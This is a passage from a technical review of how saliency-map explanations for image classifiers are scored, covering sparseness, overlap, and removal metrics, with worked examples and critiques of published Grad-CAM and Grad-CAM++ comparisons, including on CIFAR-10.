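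Entropy measures how spread out a map is, so lower entropy means a more concentrated map. *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) lists it as "complexity". Each cell's share of the total is $p_i = x_i/L_1$, and the entropy is $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$. Dividing by $\ln n$ makes it range from 0 for a map with one nonzero cell to 1 for a uniform map.

The crudest score is the share of cells above a threshold, such as half the map's maximum. The table gives all five scores for some invented 4×4 maps.

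| Map | Sparseness | Hoyer | Gini | Normalised entropy | Share above half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hot cell | 0.75 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Four equal hot cells | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Eight equal hot cells | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| One cell of 10, fifteen of 1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| All cells equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A map with a peak over a weak background scores as more concentrated than a map with eight equal hot cells on sparseness and the Hoyer measure, because squaring the values gives the largest one a lot of influence. It scores as less concentrated on the Gini index and entropy, because the weak background makes up 60% of its total.

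The names can also mislead. The "Sparseness" metric in Quantus, a Python package of evaluation metrics, computes the Gini index of the absolute values. A sparseness of 0.75 on a 4×4 grid therefore means one hot cell by the first formula and four equal hot cells in Quantus. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025), which deals with text, defines "sparsity" as the share of words whose scores reach a threshold of 0.1, so a lower sparsity means a more concentrated explanation.

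### Enlarging and normalising the map

Programs often compute the score after enlarging the map to 32×32 pixels. Enlarging in blocks turns each cell into 64 identical pixels. The mean and the root mean square stay the same, so the sparseness of the map with one hot cell is still 0.75. Its Gini index also stays at 0.94. But its normalised entropy rises from 0 to ln 64/ln 1024 = 0.6, and its Hoyer measure falls from 1 to 0.77. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six criteria, including that copying every value the same number of times should not change the result. The Gini index met all six, and the Hoyer measure failed only that one.

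Some dependence on the grid is unavoidable. If a score gave 1 to a single hot cell on every grid and stayed the same when each cell was copied into a block of pixels, it would give 1 to a map with 64 hot pixels out of 1,024, even though far more concentrated maps are possible at that size. The simplest solution is to compute the score on the original map grid and compare only networks whose grids have the same size.

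Bilinear interpolation also makes the score depend on where the hot cell is. With the usual settings, one hot cell in the middle of a 4×4 grid has a sparseness of 0.62 after enlargement, and one in a corner has 0.70. The corner cell spreads less because it has no neighbouring cells on two sides. A network whose maps peak in the corners would therefore look slightly more interpretable than one whose maps peak in the centre.

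Normalisation can have a much larger effect, because the min–max rule stretches even an almost flat map to the full range from 0 to 1. For a map with one cell at 1.00 and fifteen at 0.98, it raises the sparseness from about 0.00001 to 0.75, the highest possible value. This probably affects Grad-CAM++ maps more than Grad-CAM maps, whose lowest cell is often already 0.

### Why concentration might count as interpretability

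Concentration is favored because it leaves the reader less to inspect. A map with one hot cell directs the reader to an 8×8 block of pixels rather than the whole image, as a uniform map would. According to *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of pruned networks for vehicles, sparser maps are more comprehensible and human-friendly. *H-Sets* (2026) likewise uses the Gini index to measure how comprehensible an explanation is. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, states only as an assumption that concise explanations are easier to interpret and contain less noise.

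The assumption is reasonable when two maps are equally faithful, because the one with fewer important regions is usually quicker to read. But none of the formulas measures faithfulness. They don't use the positions of the cells either, so moving the hot cell from the ship to an empty patch of sky leaves every score on the original grid unchanged. The Quantus documentation describes its metric as a test that predictive features have large contributions and irrelevant ones have negligible contributions. The Gini index can't test that, because the calculation doesn't identify which features are predictive.

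A small wrong region therefore scores well. The classifier that recognised horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph would probably have very concentrated maps, and a researcher who ranked networks by sparseness might prefer it to a network that used the whole horse. For most purposes that would be the wrong choice, although the tag is easy to spot on the map.

Concentration also conflicts with the purpose of Grad-CAM++, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed to cover more of the object. In their invented network with 80 cells, two parts of the object nearly vanish from the Grad-CAM map but are visible in the Grad-CAM++ map. If the active cells of the three feature maps do not overlap, the Grad-CAM map has a sparseness of 0.53 and the Grad-CAM++ map has 0.49.

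The right amount of concentration also depends on the picture. When a frog fills the frame, a network may use its whole body to recognise it, and a faithful map would then be nearly uniform. If network A has a mean sparseness of 0.5 and network B has 0.4, A may rely on fewer regions, but that is not necessarily better.

### Overlap with an outlined object

Overlap scores do take position into account. Most of them first turn the map into a region by keeping only the cells or pixels above a threshold. Let $h$ be the area of the object that the region covers, $e$ the extra area outside the object, and $m$ the area of the object that the region misses. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the shared area divided by the combined area:

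$$\text{IoU} = \frac{h}{h+e+m}$$

It is 0 if the region and the object do not touch and 1 if they coincide. The Tversky index adds a weight for each kind of error:

$$T = \frac{h}{h + \alpha e + \beta m}$$

The Tversky index equals IoU when its weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1. A larger $\alpha$ lowers the score of maps that spill into the background, and a larger $\beta$ lowers the score of maps that cover only part of the object.

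Two other scores do not use the threshold. The pointing game gives a map 1 if its highest value lies on the object and 0 otherwise. The energy pointing game is the share of the map's total importance that lies on the object, or inside a box around it. The earlier example of a ship with a share of 0.2 used this score.

Suppose a ship fills four cells of a 4×4 grid. One map marks a single cell of the ship, another marks the whole ship and four cells of water equally, and a third marks a single cell of water.

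| Score | One ship cell | Ship and four water cells | One water cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Tversky, α = 0.8, β = 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Tversky, α = 0.2, β = 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Share of importance on the ship | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

All the overlap scores penalise the water cell for being in the wrong place, which sparseness cannot do. They differ on the other two maps because their formulas penalise missing part of the ship by different amounts. A network may need only the bow to recognise a ship, in which case the map with one ship cell is correct and its IoU of 0.25 is misleading.

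### The localisation results for Grad-CAM++

Chattopadhyay and colleagues used IoU to compare Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs with boxes around the objects. They fine-tuned a VGG-16 network on the training photographs and made maps for the validation photographs, keeping only those with a box for at least one of the network's five most likely classes. They applied the min–max rule to each map, then tried three thresholds.

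| Threshold | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Grad-CAM++ scored higher at every threshold, and its lead was larger at the higher ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues take this as evidence that Grad-CAM marks objects too weakly. The scores are consistent with that view, but using the same threshold for both methods also favours the one with broader maps. If each method had used its best of the three thresholds, Grad-CAM++ would have scored 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.33, which is half the lead at the 0.25 threshold.

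The scores also need a baseline. A map that marks the whole picture has an IoU equal to the share of the picture that the object fills, so it would score 0.4 for an object that fills 40%. At a threshold of 0, Grad-CAM++ probably marks almost the whole picture, because its maps rarely contain zeros before normalisation. If so, its score of 0.34 mostly reflects the size of the boxes, and the best result, 0.38, is only slightly higher.

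### From single maps to networks

The VOC experiment compares methods on one network. To rate networks, researchers average an overlap score over many pictures.

Colombo, Fiorenza and Mongardi, in *A Flexible Metric-Based Approach to Assess Neural Network Interpretability in Image Classification*, measured overlap with the object using the Tversky index. They collected 307 pictures from the web, about 30 for each of ten ImageNet classes, and outlined the objects by hand. They made Grad-CAM maps with five networks for the 300 pictures that all five classified correctly. To avoid depending on one threshold, they raised the threshold in steps of 0.05, averaged the index over the pictures at each step, and used the area under the resulting curve as the network's score.

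With more weight on extra area, MobileNet came first with 0.51 and InceptionV3 second with 0.44. With more weight on missed area, InceptionV3 came first with 0.52 and MobileNet had 0.46. Colombo and colleagues name MobileNet the best overall, but that ranking depends on how much one minds background in the map, which is a preference of the researcher. (The formula they print has the two weights the other way round from their explanation. Their description of InceptionV3's maps as larger than the objects suggests that the explanation is the correct version.)

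A high score doesn't show that a network uses object shapes, although they also describe the score as showing which network does so most faithfully. A network that recognised ships by their grey paint would also have maps on the hull, and would score just as well as one that used the hull's outline.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, in *Explanation Alignment*, average IoU and the pointing game in the same way and call the result explanation alignment:

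$$EA = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

where $A_i$ is the overlap score for picture $i$ and $N$ the number of pictures. They interpret it as how often a network makes its decisions for the right reasons.

Bang and colleagues' best evidence comes from an experiment in which they controlled what the networks could rely on. They added a coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one small network with colours that indicated the digit and another with random colours. Both networks were at least 98% accurate on pictures where the colour indicated the digit. When the colours were randomised, the first network's accuracy fell to 46%, which confirmed that it had relied on the square. Its maps had already indicated this, because their highest value was on the digit in only 4.8% of pictures, compared with 69.9% for the other network. These maps came from plain pixel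 gradients, but Grad-CAM gave a similar result for photographs of faces. The maps for a network that had learned to predict smiles from hair colour never had their highest value on the mouth, while those for a network trained on balanced pictures had it there 26.3% of the time.

So explanation alignment can detect a shortcut only if it lies outside the object. Bang and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a network that recognises apples only by their red colour.

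In a further experiment, Bang and colleagues trained three copies of the smile network on the same balanced pictures. All three had an accuracy of 92% or 93%, but the Grad-CAM map peaked on the mouth in 84% of pictures for one copy, 39% for another and 0.2% for the third, whose maps usually peaked on the nose. The coarse map grid may explain part of the difference, because the nose and mouth are probably only a cell or two apart on it. Even so, a difference this large between copies could easily be mistaken for a difference between designs. With the whole face as the outline, all three copies scored above 99%, so a loose outline can hide the difference completely.

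Bang and colleagues also scored 195 ImageNet networks. Rankings by IoU and by the pointing game were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The choice of mapping method mattered much more than the choice of score. Mean IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with pixel gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, which was available for 150 of the networks. With pixel gradients, transformers scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues attribute this partly to the blocky maps that pixel gradients produce on transformers, and warn against comparing the two types of network directly.

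*Shared Interest...Sometimes*, by Morrison, Mehra and Perer, compared maps from four networks with regions that people had marked in 100 ImageNet pictures. The ranking of the networks depended partly on the method used to make the maps. Swin, a transformer, had the highest mean IoU of the four with Grad-CAM (0.264) but the lowest with XRAI (0.079), a method that scores whole segments of the picture. The two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and EfficientNet B6, were at about 0.2 with both methods. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks agree with people more than transformers do under XRAI, and less under Grad-CAM. The claim about Grad-CAM is too strong, because the other transformer, CaiT, came last with that method at 0.101, and Swin's lead over ResNet-101 was not statistically significant. But the change in Swin's position shows that results from one method are not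 enough to determine which network agrees best with people.

### The map that people preferred

Researchers can also ask people which map is better, instead of computing overlap with an outline. Chattopadhyay and colleagues showed 13 people who knew nothing about deep learning 250 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of the five classes that VGG-16 recognised best. For each picture, the participants were told the class and saw one map from Grad-CAM and one from Grad-CAM++, without knowing which was which. They chose the map they felt "best described the object in the image", or answered that the two were the same.

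Each picture's votes added up to one point. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. Excluding the points for "same", Grad-CAM++ received about two-thirds of the total.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the network. However, the participants judged plausibility, meaning how well a map fitted an object they could see and whose name they knew. They could not have judged faithfulness, because they had no information about what the network's output depended on. They would probably have preferred a hand-drawn outline of the object, made without running the network, to the maps from either method.

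The participants' preference is also no reason to trust the network more, because both maps explained the same output of the same VGG-16. The study supports a narrower claim, that people find Grad-CAM++ maps a better description of the object, at least on large photographs that the network classifies well.

### Scores and what people learn from a map

A better test of whether maps help people is to have them predict what the network will do. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, ran such a test with 166 people who had a background in information technology. Each person saw maps from only one method, either Grad-CAM, LIME (which fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one picture) or guided backpropagation (a gradient method that produces pixel-level detail). All the maps came from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

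In each of twelve rounds, the participants looked at three pictures from one class, each with its map. They estimated the network's accuracy for that class and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

| Result | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error of accuracy estimates, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
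| Quantus "Sparseness" | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Entropy | 10.49 | 9.30 | 10.11 |
| Share of importance inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Grad-CAM helped people most, though not by much, and its lead over guided backpropagation in the predictions for single pictures was not significant. All three groups made only moderately fewer errors than the 50% expected from guessing. Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the groups, so asking people whether they liked the maps would not have revealed which ones helped. The way Kares and colleagues displayed the maps may explain part of Grad-CAM's lead. They laid the Grad-CAM maps over a clearly visible picture and the LIME maps over a faint one, but showed the guided backpropagation maps without the picture.

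Kares and colleagues take a low value of "Sparseness" to mean a concise map, and on that basis call Grad-CAM the most concise method. But they used Quantus, whose "Sparseness" is higher for more concentrated maps. With the direction corrected, the two concentration scores in the table agree that guided backpropagation is the most concentrated and Grad-CAM the least. The method with the least concentrated maps was therefore the one that helped people most. (The coarse grid accounts for some of Grad-CAM's high entropy. If the pictures had the usual 224×224 pixels, even a map with a single hot cell on a 7×7 grid would have an entropy of 6.9 after enlargement in blocks, and the maximum is 10.8.)

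The correction also changes the results within each group. Kares and colleagues report that higher "Sparseness" went with more accurate estimates for LIME and guided backpropagation. They call this counterintuitive, but it is the result expected from the argument for concentration. For Grad-CAM, the only significant result on concentration was in the opposite direction, with more diffuse maps going with better estimates. This is some evidence against using concentration to measure interpretability for the Grad-CAM family.

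The overlap score did better, in that a larger share of importance inside the box went with more accurate estimates for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. The effect for Grad-CAM was small, since raising the share from 0.39 to 0.49 would correspond to an improvement of about 1.4 percentage points. People probably assume that a network whose maps fall on the object is accurate, which would be right for the classes that ResNet-50 recognises well, and this may explain the effect.

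All of these associations are tentative. Each score was averaged within a round, so each group had only twelve values per score, one for each class. The statistical model accounted for differences between people but not for differences in how easy the classes were to judge, so the results probably look more certain than they are. The study compared methods on one network and did not include Grad-CAM++. Its main lesson is that a better score cannot replace a test of what people learn.

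### What it would take on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 does not include object outlines, so a researcher cannot compute any of these overlap scores from the dataset alone. Concentration scores do not need outlines, which makes them tempting to use on CIFAR-10 even though they are less closely related to what a reader would want to know.

Bang and colleagues suggest getting outlines for a dataset that lacks them either by having people draw them or by running a segmentation model, a network that marks the pixels belonging to an object. At an assumed 30 seconds per image, drawing outlines for all 10,000 test images would take about 83 hours, and a random sample of 1,000 would take a little over eight. The sample would usually be enough, because if the IoU varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean over 1,000 images has a standard error of about 0.006. A second person should outline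 some of the same images to measure how far two people agree.

Two people outlining the same object in a CIFAR-10 image may not agree closely, because the images are so small. Suppose one person outlines an object as a 16×16 pixel square and another draws each side one pixel further in. The IoU between the two outlines is 196/256, or 0.77. For an object 112 pixels wide in an ordinary photograph, the same one-pixel disagreement would give an IoU of 0.96.

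A segmentation model would save most of the work but add its own mistakes, so someone would still have to check a sample by hand. Mistakes are most likely on blurred or unusual objects, where the classifiers are also likely to differ.

Even with perfect outlines, IoU would depend on how the program enlarges the coarse map. Suppose a 16×16 object is centred on one cell of a 4×4 grid, extending halfway into each neighbouring cell, and only that central cell is hot. If the program enlarges the map in blocks, the hot region is 8×8 pixels and the IoU is 64/256 = 0.25. No choice of whole cells can give an IoU above 0.5 for this object. If the program uses bilinear interpolation and counts every non-zero pixel, the hot region grows to exactly 16×16 pixels and the IoU is 1. The network, map and outline are the same in both cases, so comparing networks by IoU on CIFAR-10 is meaningless unless the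 researcher enlarges all the maps in the same way and uses the same threshold.

Researchers can also avoid the need for outlines by combining pictures. They can put a ship, a cat, a frog and a truck into a 2×2 mosaic, make the map for "ship", and measure the share of importance that falls on the ship's quarter. A uniform map would score 0.25. A network with global average pooling can process the larger 64×64 image without retraining, although it was not trained on mosaics and may behave differently on them. The water around the ship counts as correct because it is in the same quarter. The test therefore checks whether the map highlights evidence for the right class, without assuming that the evidence lies on the object.

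## Scores from hiding parts of the image

A removal score measures how a network's output changes when a program hides or keeps parts of the image according to the heat map. Researchers can compute it on CIFAR-10 without adding object outlines. Unlike an overlap score, it can also give a map a high score for highlighting the water around a ship if the network depends on the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues did a similar test by hand when they cut the source tag out of horse pictures. Removal scores automate this test, which makes them the most direct attempt to measure faithfulness.

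### Keeping what the map highlights

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced three removal scores together with Grad-CAM++. They multiply each pixel of the image by the heat map's value at that point, so that highlighted regions stay bright and the rest goes dark. Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence in its predicted class for the full image $i$, $O_i$ its confidence in the same class for the darkened image, and $N$ the number of images. Then

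$$\text{average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\ Y_i - O_i)}{Y_i}, \qquad \text{increase in confidence} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[O_i > Y_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (The paper's printed formula for average drop lacks the division by $N$, but the text describes an average.) A low average drop and a high increase in confidence count as good. The win rate is the percentage of images on which one method's drop is smaller than another's, so a high win rate is good, but it cannot rate a single method or network.

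If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 on one image and rises from 0.6 to 0.7 on another, the drops are 50% and 0%, so the average drop is 25%. The rise doesn't offset the fall because the formula sets negative drops to zero. The increase in confidence is 50% because confidence rose on one of the two images. Each drop is relative, so a fall from 0.2 to 0.1 would count as much as the fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

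Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM on three networks and two datasets. In the table, a method's name stands for its score in per cent.

| Network and dataset | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Win rate of Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 36.84 | 46.56 | 17.05 | 13.42 | 70.72 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 19.53 | 28.54 | 18.96 | 21.43 | 61.47 |
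| AlexNet, ImageNet | 62.75 | 82.86 | 8.24 | 3.16 | 86.56 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 29.16 | 45.82 | 19.76 | 14.38 | 72.79 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28.90 | 30.36 | 22.16 | 22.11 | 60.51 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 16.19 | 20.86 | 19.52 | 21.99 | 58.61 |

Grad-CAM++ had the smaller average drop in every comparison, but on PASCAL VOC 2007, Grad-CAM raised the network's confidence more often with both VGG-16 and ResNet-50. This is possibly because confidence rises when the map hides something distracting, and Grad-CAM's narrower maps hide more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues still present the VOC results as further support for Grad-CAM++, which is fair for two of the three scores. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the two methods are nearly tied on every score except the win rate. ResNet-50 ends with global average pooling, where the cell-by-cell weighting of Grad-CAM++ has no effect, so the large leads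 on VGG-16 and AlexNet may be a poor guide to results on the usual CIFAR-10 networks.

A broad map leaves more of the image visible, which makes a small drop in confidence easier to achieve. To check whether this explained their results, Chattopadhyay and colleagues kept the same share of pixels for both methods, choosing those with the highest values in each map, and blacked out the rest. At every share they tried, the Grad-CAM++ pixels preserved at least as much confidence as the Grad-CAM pixels. This is good evidence that Grad-CAM++ ranks regions at least as well on that network. But the scores in the table use the full maps, so we can't tell from this test how much of the gap in average drop comes from ranking and how much from map size.

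### A map of all ones

A map can get a perfect average drop of 0% without containing any information about the network or the image. If every value in the map is 1, multiplying the image by the map changes nothing, so $O_i$ equals $Y_i$ for every image.

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues used a method they call Fake-CAM to demonstrate the problem. Its map is 1 everywhere except a 0 in the top-left pixel. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an average drop of 0.15% for VGG-16 and 0.38% for ResNet-50. The best real method, Score-CAM, which sets its channel weights by measuring confidence on masked images, had average drops of 26.13% and 8.61%.

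The single black pixel also gives Fake-CAM an excellent increase in confidence, 45.51% and 47.54% on the same two networks. Changing one corner pixel moves the confidence very slightly, and nearly half the time it moves up. The score counts every rise, however small. (Poppi and colleagues write that Fake-CAM beat the real methods on both scores for all six of their networks. Their own table has exceptions for the increase in confidence, such as ResNet-101, where Score-CAM had 47.93% and Fake-CAM 43.98%.)

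Their remedy, called ADCC, combines average drop with two other quantities. Coherency, $C$, measures whether the map survives its own test. The program darkens the image according to the map, makes a new map from the darkened image, and computes the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Complexity, $K$, is the sum of the map's values as a share of the largest possible sum, so it is 1 for a map of all ones. With the average drop $D$ written as a fraction,

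$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{C} + \dfrac{1}{1-K} + \dfrac{1}{1-D}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to 0 whenever one of its parts is. One of those parts is 1 minus the complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is only 0.01%.

The correction also changes the comparison between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Grad-CAM++ had the smaller average drop on all six networks but the higher ADCC on only three.

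| Network | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Average drop, Grad-CAM | ADCC, Grad-CAM++ | ADCC, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 32.88 | 66.42 | 75.65 | 53.52 |
| ResNet-18 | 17.85 | 42.90 | 74.24 | 69.98 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.82 | 32.99 | 75.86 | 75.27 |
| ResNet-101 | 11.38 | 29.38 | 76.34 | 76.40 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 11.12 | 28.06 | 73.16 | 76.09 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 9.74 | 24.12 | 74.61 | 77.62 |

The difference in ADCC is mostly due to complexity, which on ResNet-50 was 44% for Grad-CAM++ and 22% for Grad-CAM. Whether Grad-CAM++ is better therefore depends on how heavily large maps are penalized, and the equal weights in ADCC are only one possible choice.

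ADCC gives all-ones maps a low score, but it can still give a high score to a map that ignores the network. For example, the map could be the same blob in the centre of every picture. Its coherency would be 100% because the map never changes. If its complexity were 20% and its average drop were 40% (a figure invented for this example), its ADCC would be 3/(1 + 1.25 + 1.67), or 77%, which is higher than either real method achieved on ResNet-50.

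The two sets of results also differ for the same methods on the same networks and images. Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 with ImageNet is 46.56% in one paper and 66.42% in the other, and the figures for Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 are 28.90% and 12.82%. Differences in trained weights, image preparation or normalisation of the maps could explain these gaps. A researcher comparing a new network with published ones has to recompute all the scores with the same program.

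### Removing regions in order

Other removal scores use only the map's ranking of the regions, not its values. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) defined two that many later studies use, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the program sets the most important pixels to zero, a few at a time, and records the confidence after each step. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means confidence fell quickly. For insertion, the program starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

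The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, measures the same fall from the other side. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ of $L$ removal steps and $f$ the network's output for the class. For one image,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\right)$$

and researchers average this over many images. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019), for example, divides the sum by eleven. When the most relevant regions go first, a high AOPC is good. When the least relevant go first, the output should hardly change until late, so a low AOPC is good. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) proposes using the average gap between the two curves, where a large gap is good.

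Suppose a network is 80% confident that a picture shows a ship, and the map ranks the picture's four quarters in the order hull, water, sky, sky.

| Quarters removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, most relevant first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Confidence, least relevant first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion score of 0.24. The AOPC is (0 + 0.5 + 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.7)/5 = 0.52 when the most relevant quarters are hidden first and 0.18 when the least relevant are hidden first, so the gap is 0.34. A map with the reverse ranking would have a deletion score of 0.66 and a gap of −0.34.

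AOPC equals the starting output minus the average height of the curve, so a network that starts out more confident can reach a higher AOPC with an equally good map. The 2015 paper likewise describes the gap as a joint indicator of the heat map, the network's scoring of the class, and the way of hiding regions.

Fake-CAM does poorly on deletion because the score depends only on the order of the pixels. Nearly all of Fake-CAM's values are tied, so the program removes pixels in an arbitrary order. On VGG-16, Poppi and colleagues measured a deletion score of 32.87% for Fake-CAM, compared with 8.82% for Grad-CAM++ and 11.12% for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Insertion was less reliable for detecting Fake-CAM, which scored 35.70% on the same network, far better than Grad-CAM's 19.56% and just short of the 36.60% for Grad-CAM++.

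Deletion and insertion also favour different shapes of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) explains that deletion rewards a map that pinpoints a few important regions, whereas insertion rewards a more spread-out map that includes useful secondary details. When its method used a finer grid, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090 and insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. The paper prefers deletion because its early steps test images that are still close to the original. On CIFAR-10, a network with a 7×7 map grid and one with a 4×4 grid may therefore get different scores because of grid size alone.

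Small samples also make it hard to rank methods by these scores. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports insertion and deletion scores for several methods on 100 CIFAR images. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the scores, had the highest insertion score, 0.61. It averages random masks, weighting each by the classifier's confidence in the masked image. DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activation back to the pixels, scored 0.57. The standard deviation between images is about 0.2, so each mean has a standard error of about 0.02 and the order of these two methods is uncertain. Their deletion scores were nearly equal, at 0.124 for RISE and 0.127 for DeepLIFT.

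### Why pixel-by-pixel tests fail on coarse maps

Faithfulness correlation tests the size of the map's values, and not only their order. The program picks many random sets of pixels and replaces each set with a fixed colour. If $a_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$ and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the pixels in set $S$, the score is the correlation, across the sets, between the total importance removed and the fall in the output:

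$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\ \ f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})\right)$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value is good.

Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, computed this score for four heat-map methods on three networks and three datasets. All the averages lay between −0.036 and 0.069. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Grad-CAM scored 0.041 and Grad-CAM++ 0.048. Caicedo and colleagues attribute the low scores to the test, because it hides separate pixels while the maps describe whole regions. Without that explanation, the scores would suggest that the maps are almost unrelated to what the networks use.

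Before smoothing, a 4×4 map on CIFAR-10 is constant within each 8×8 block of pixels, which limits its score. If the effects of removing pixels simply add up, the correlation between the map's values and the effects of removing random sets of pixels cannot exceed $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is the share of the variation in the pixels' effects that lies between blocks rather than within them. If $v$ is 1%, the best possible 4×4 map scores 0.1. Using larger random sets does not raise this limit.

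We should expect $v$ to be small. Neighbouring pixels on CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so a network can usually infer a missing pixel from those around it. Any remaining effect depends on details that a coarse map cannot represent, such as whether the pixel lies on an edge. The map also scores whole blocks, while the test hides scattered pixels. If the test hides 102 of the 1,024 pixels at random, any one block typically loses only four to nine of its 64 pixels, and a ship's hull is still easy to recognise with six pixels missing.

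### The NObSP benchmark on CIFAR-10

Caicedo and colleagues therefore switched to hiding patches. To compute their region-deletion score, they rank square patches by average importance, cover the highest-ranked patches first in ten steps, and average the fall in the class probability relative to its starting value. As with AOPC, a high score is good. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, mainly tests their own method, NObSP-CAM, which estimates each channel's contribution from a calibration set of images. But it also includes one of the few direct comparisons of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on CIFAR-10.

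Eigen-CAM, the third established method in the comparison, builds its map from the pattern that accounts for most of the variation in the last feature maps. It does not use the class score, so it produces the same map for "ship" as for "cat".

Each region-deletion figure below is an average over 200 images, the same ones for every method. The sparseness figures come from only 20 to 50 images per network, and there are no sparseness figures for MobileNetV2.

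| Network | Region deletion: Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | Sparseness: Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.629 | 0.610 | 0.647 | 0.258 | 0.259 | 0.617 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.601 | 0.604 | 0.580 | – | – | – |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.551 | 0.549 | 0.521 | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.529 |
| RegNetY-400MF | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.587 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.569 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differ by only 0.002 to 0.004 on three of the four networks. Grad-CAM leads by 0.019 on ResNet-18, but that may also be noise. Caicedo and colleagues report significance tests only for NObSP-CAM against Grad-CAM, and a gap of 0.018 between those two methods on the same network and images was not significant. The large advantage Grad-CAM++ has in average drop on ImageNet does not appear in these results.

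Caicedo and colleagues conclude that sparseness and faithfulness do not always go together. Their main table covers twelve combinations of network and dataset, which also include small ImageNet-style pictures and skin lesions. Eigen-CAM produced the most concentrated maps in all twelve, but it had the lowest mean region-deletion score, 0.582 compared with 0.614 for Grad-CAM and 0.604 for Grad-CAM++. The conclusion is a valid warning against treating concentration as evidence of faithfulness.

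On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, however, Eigen-CAM leads on both scores. That lead over Grad-CAM is also only 0.018, but it recurs on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where Eigen-CAM scored 0.768 and Grad-CAM 0.738. Out of 24 combinations in the full results, these are the only two in which Eigen-CAM beats Grad-CAM, and both use ResNet-18 on pictures at their original 32×32 size. For the other three networks, Caicedo and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR pictures to 128×128 to avoid overly coarse feature maps. It is therefore unclear whether the exception comes from the design of ResNet-18, the picture size or the patches. (The patch sizes they list start at inputs of 64 pixels, so they leave open what they used at 32.)

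Eigen-CAM's success is plausible because a CIFAR-10 picture usually has one prominent object, and the strongest pattern in the feature maps often corresponds to the object that determines the class. Covering that object lowers the class probability, even though Eigen-CAM does not use the class to make its map. A map can therefore score well on region deletion even if it cannot explain why the network predicted "ship" rather than "airplane".

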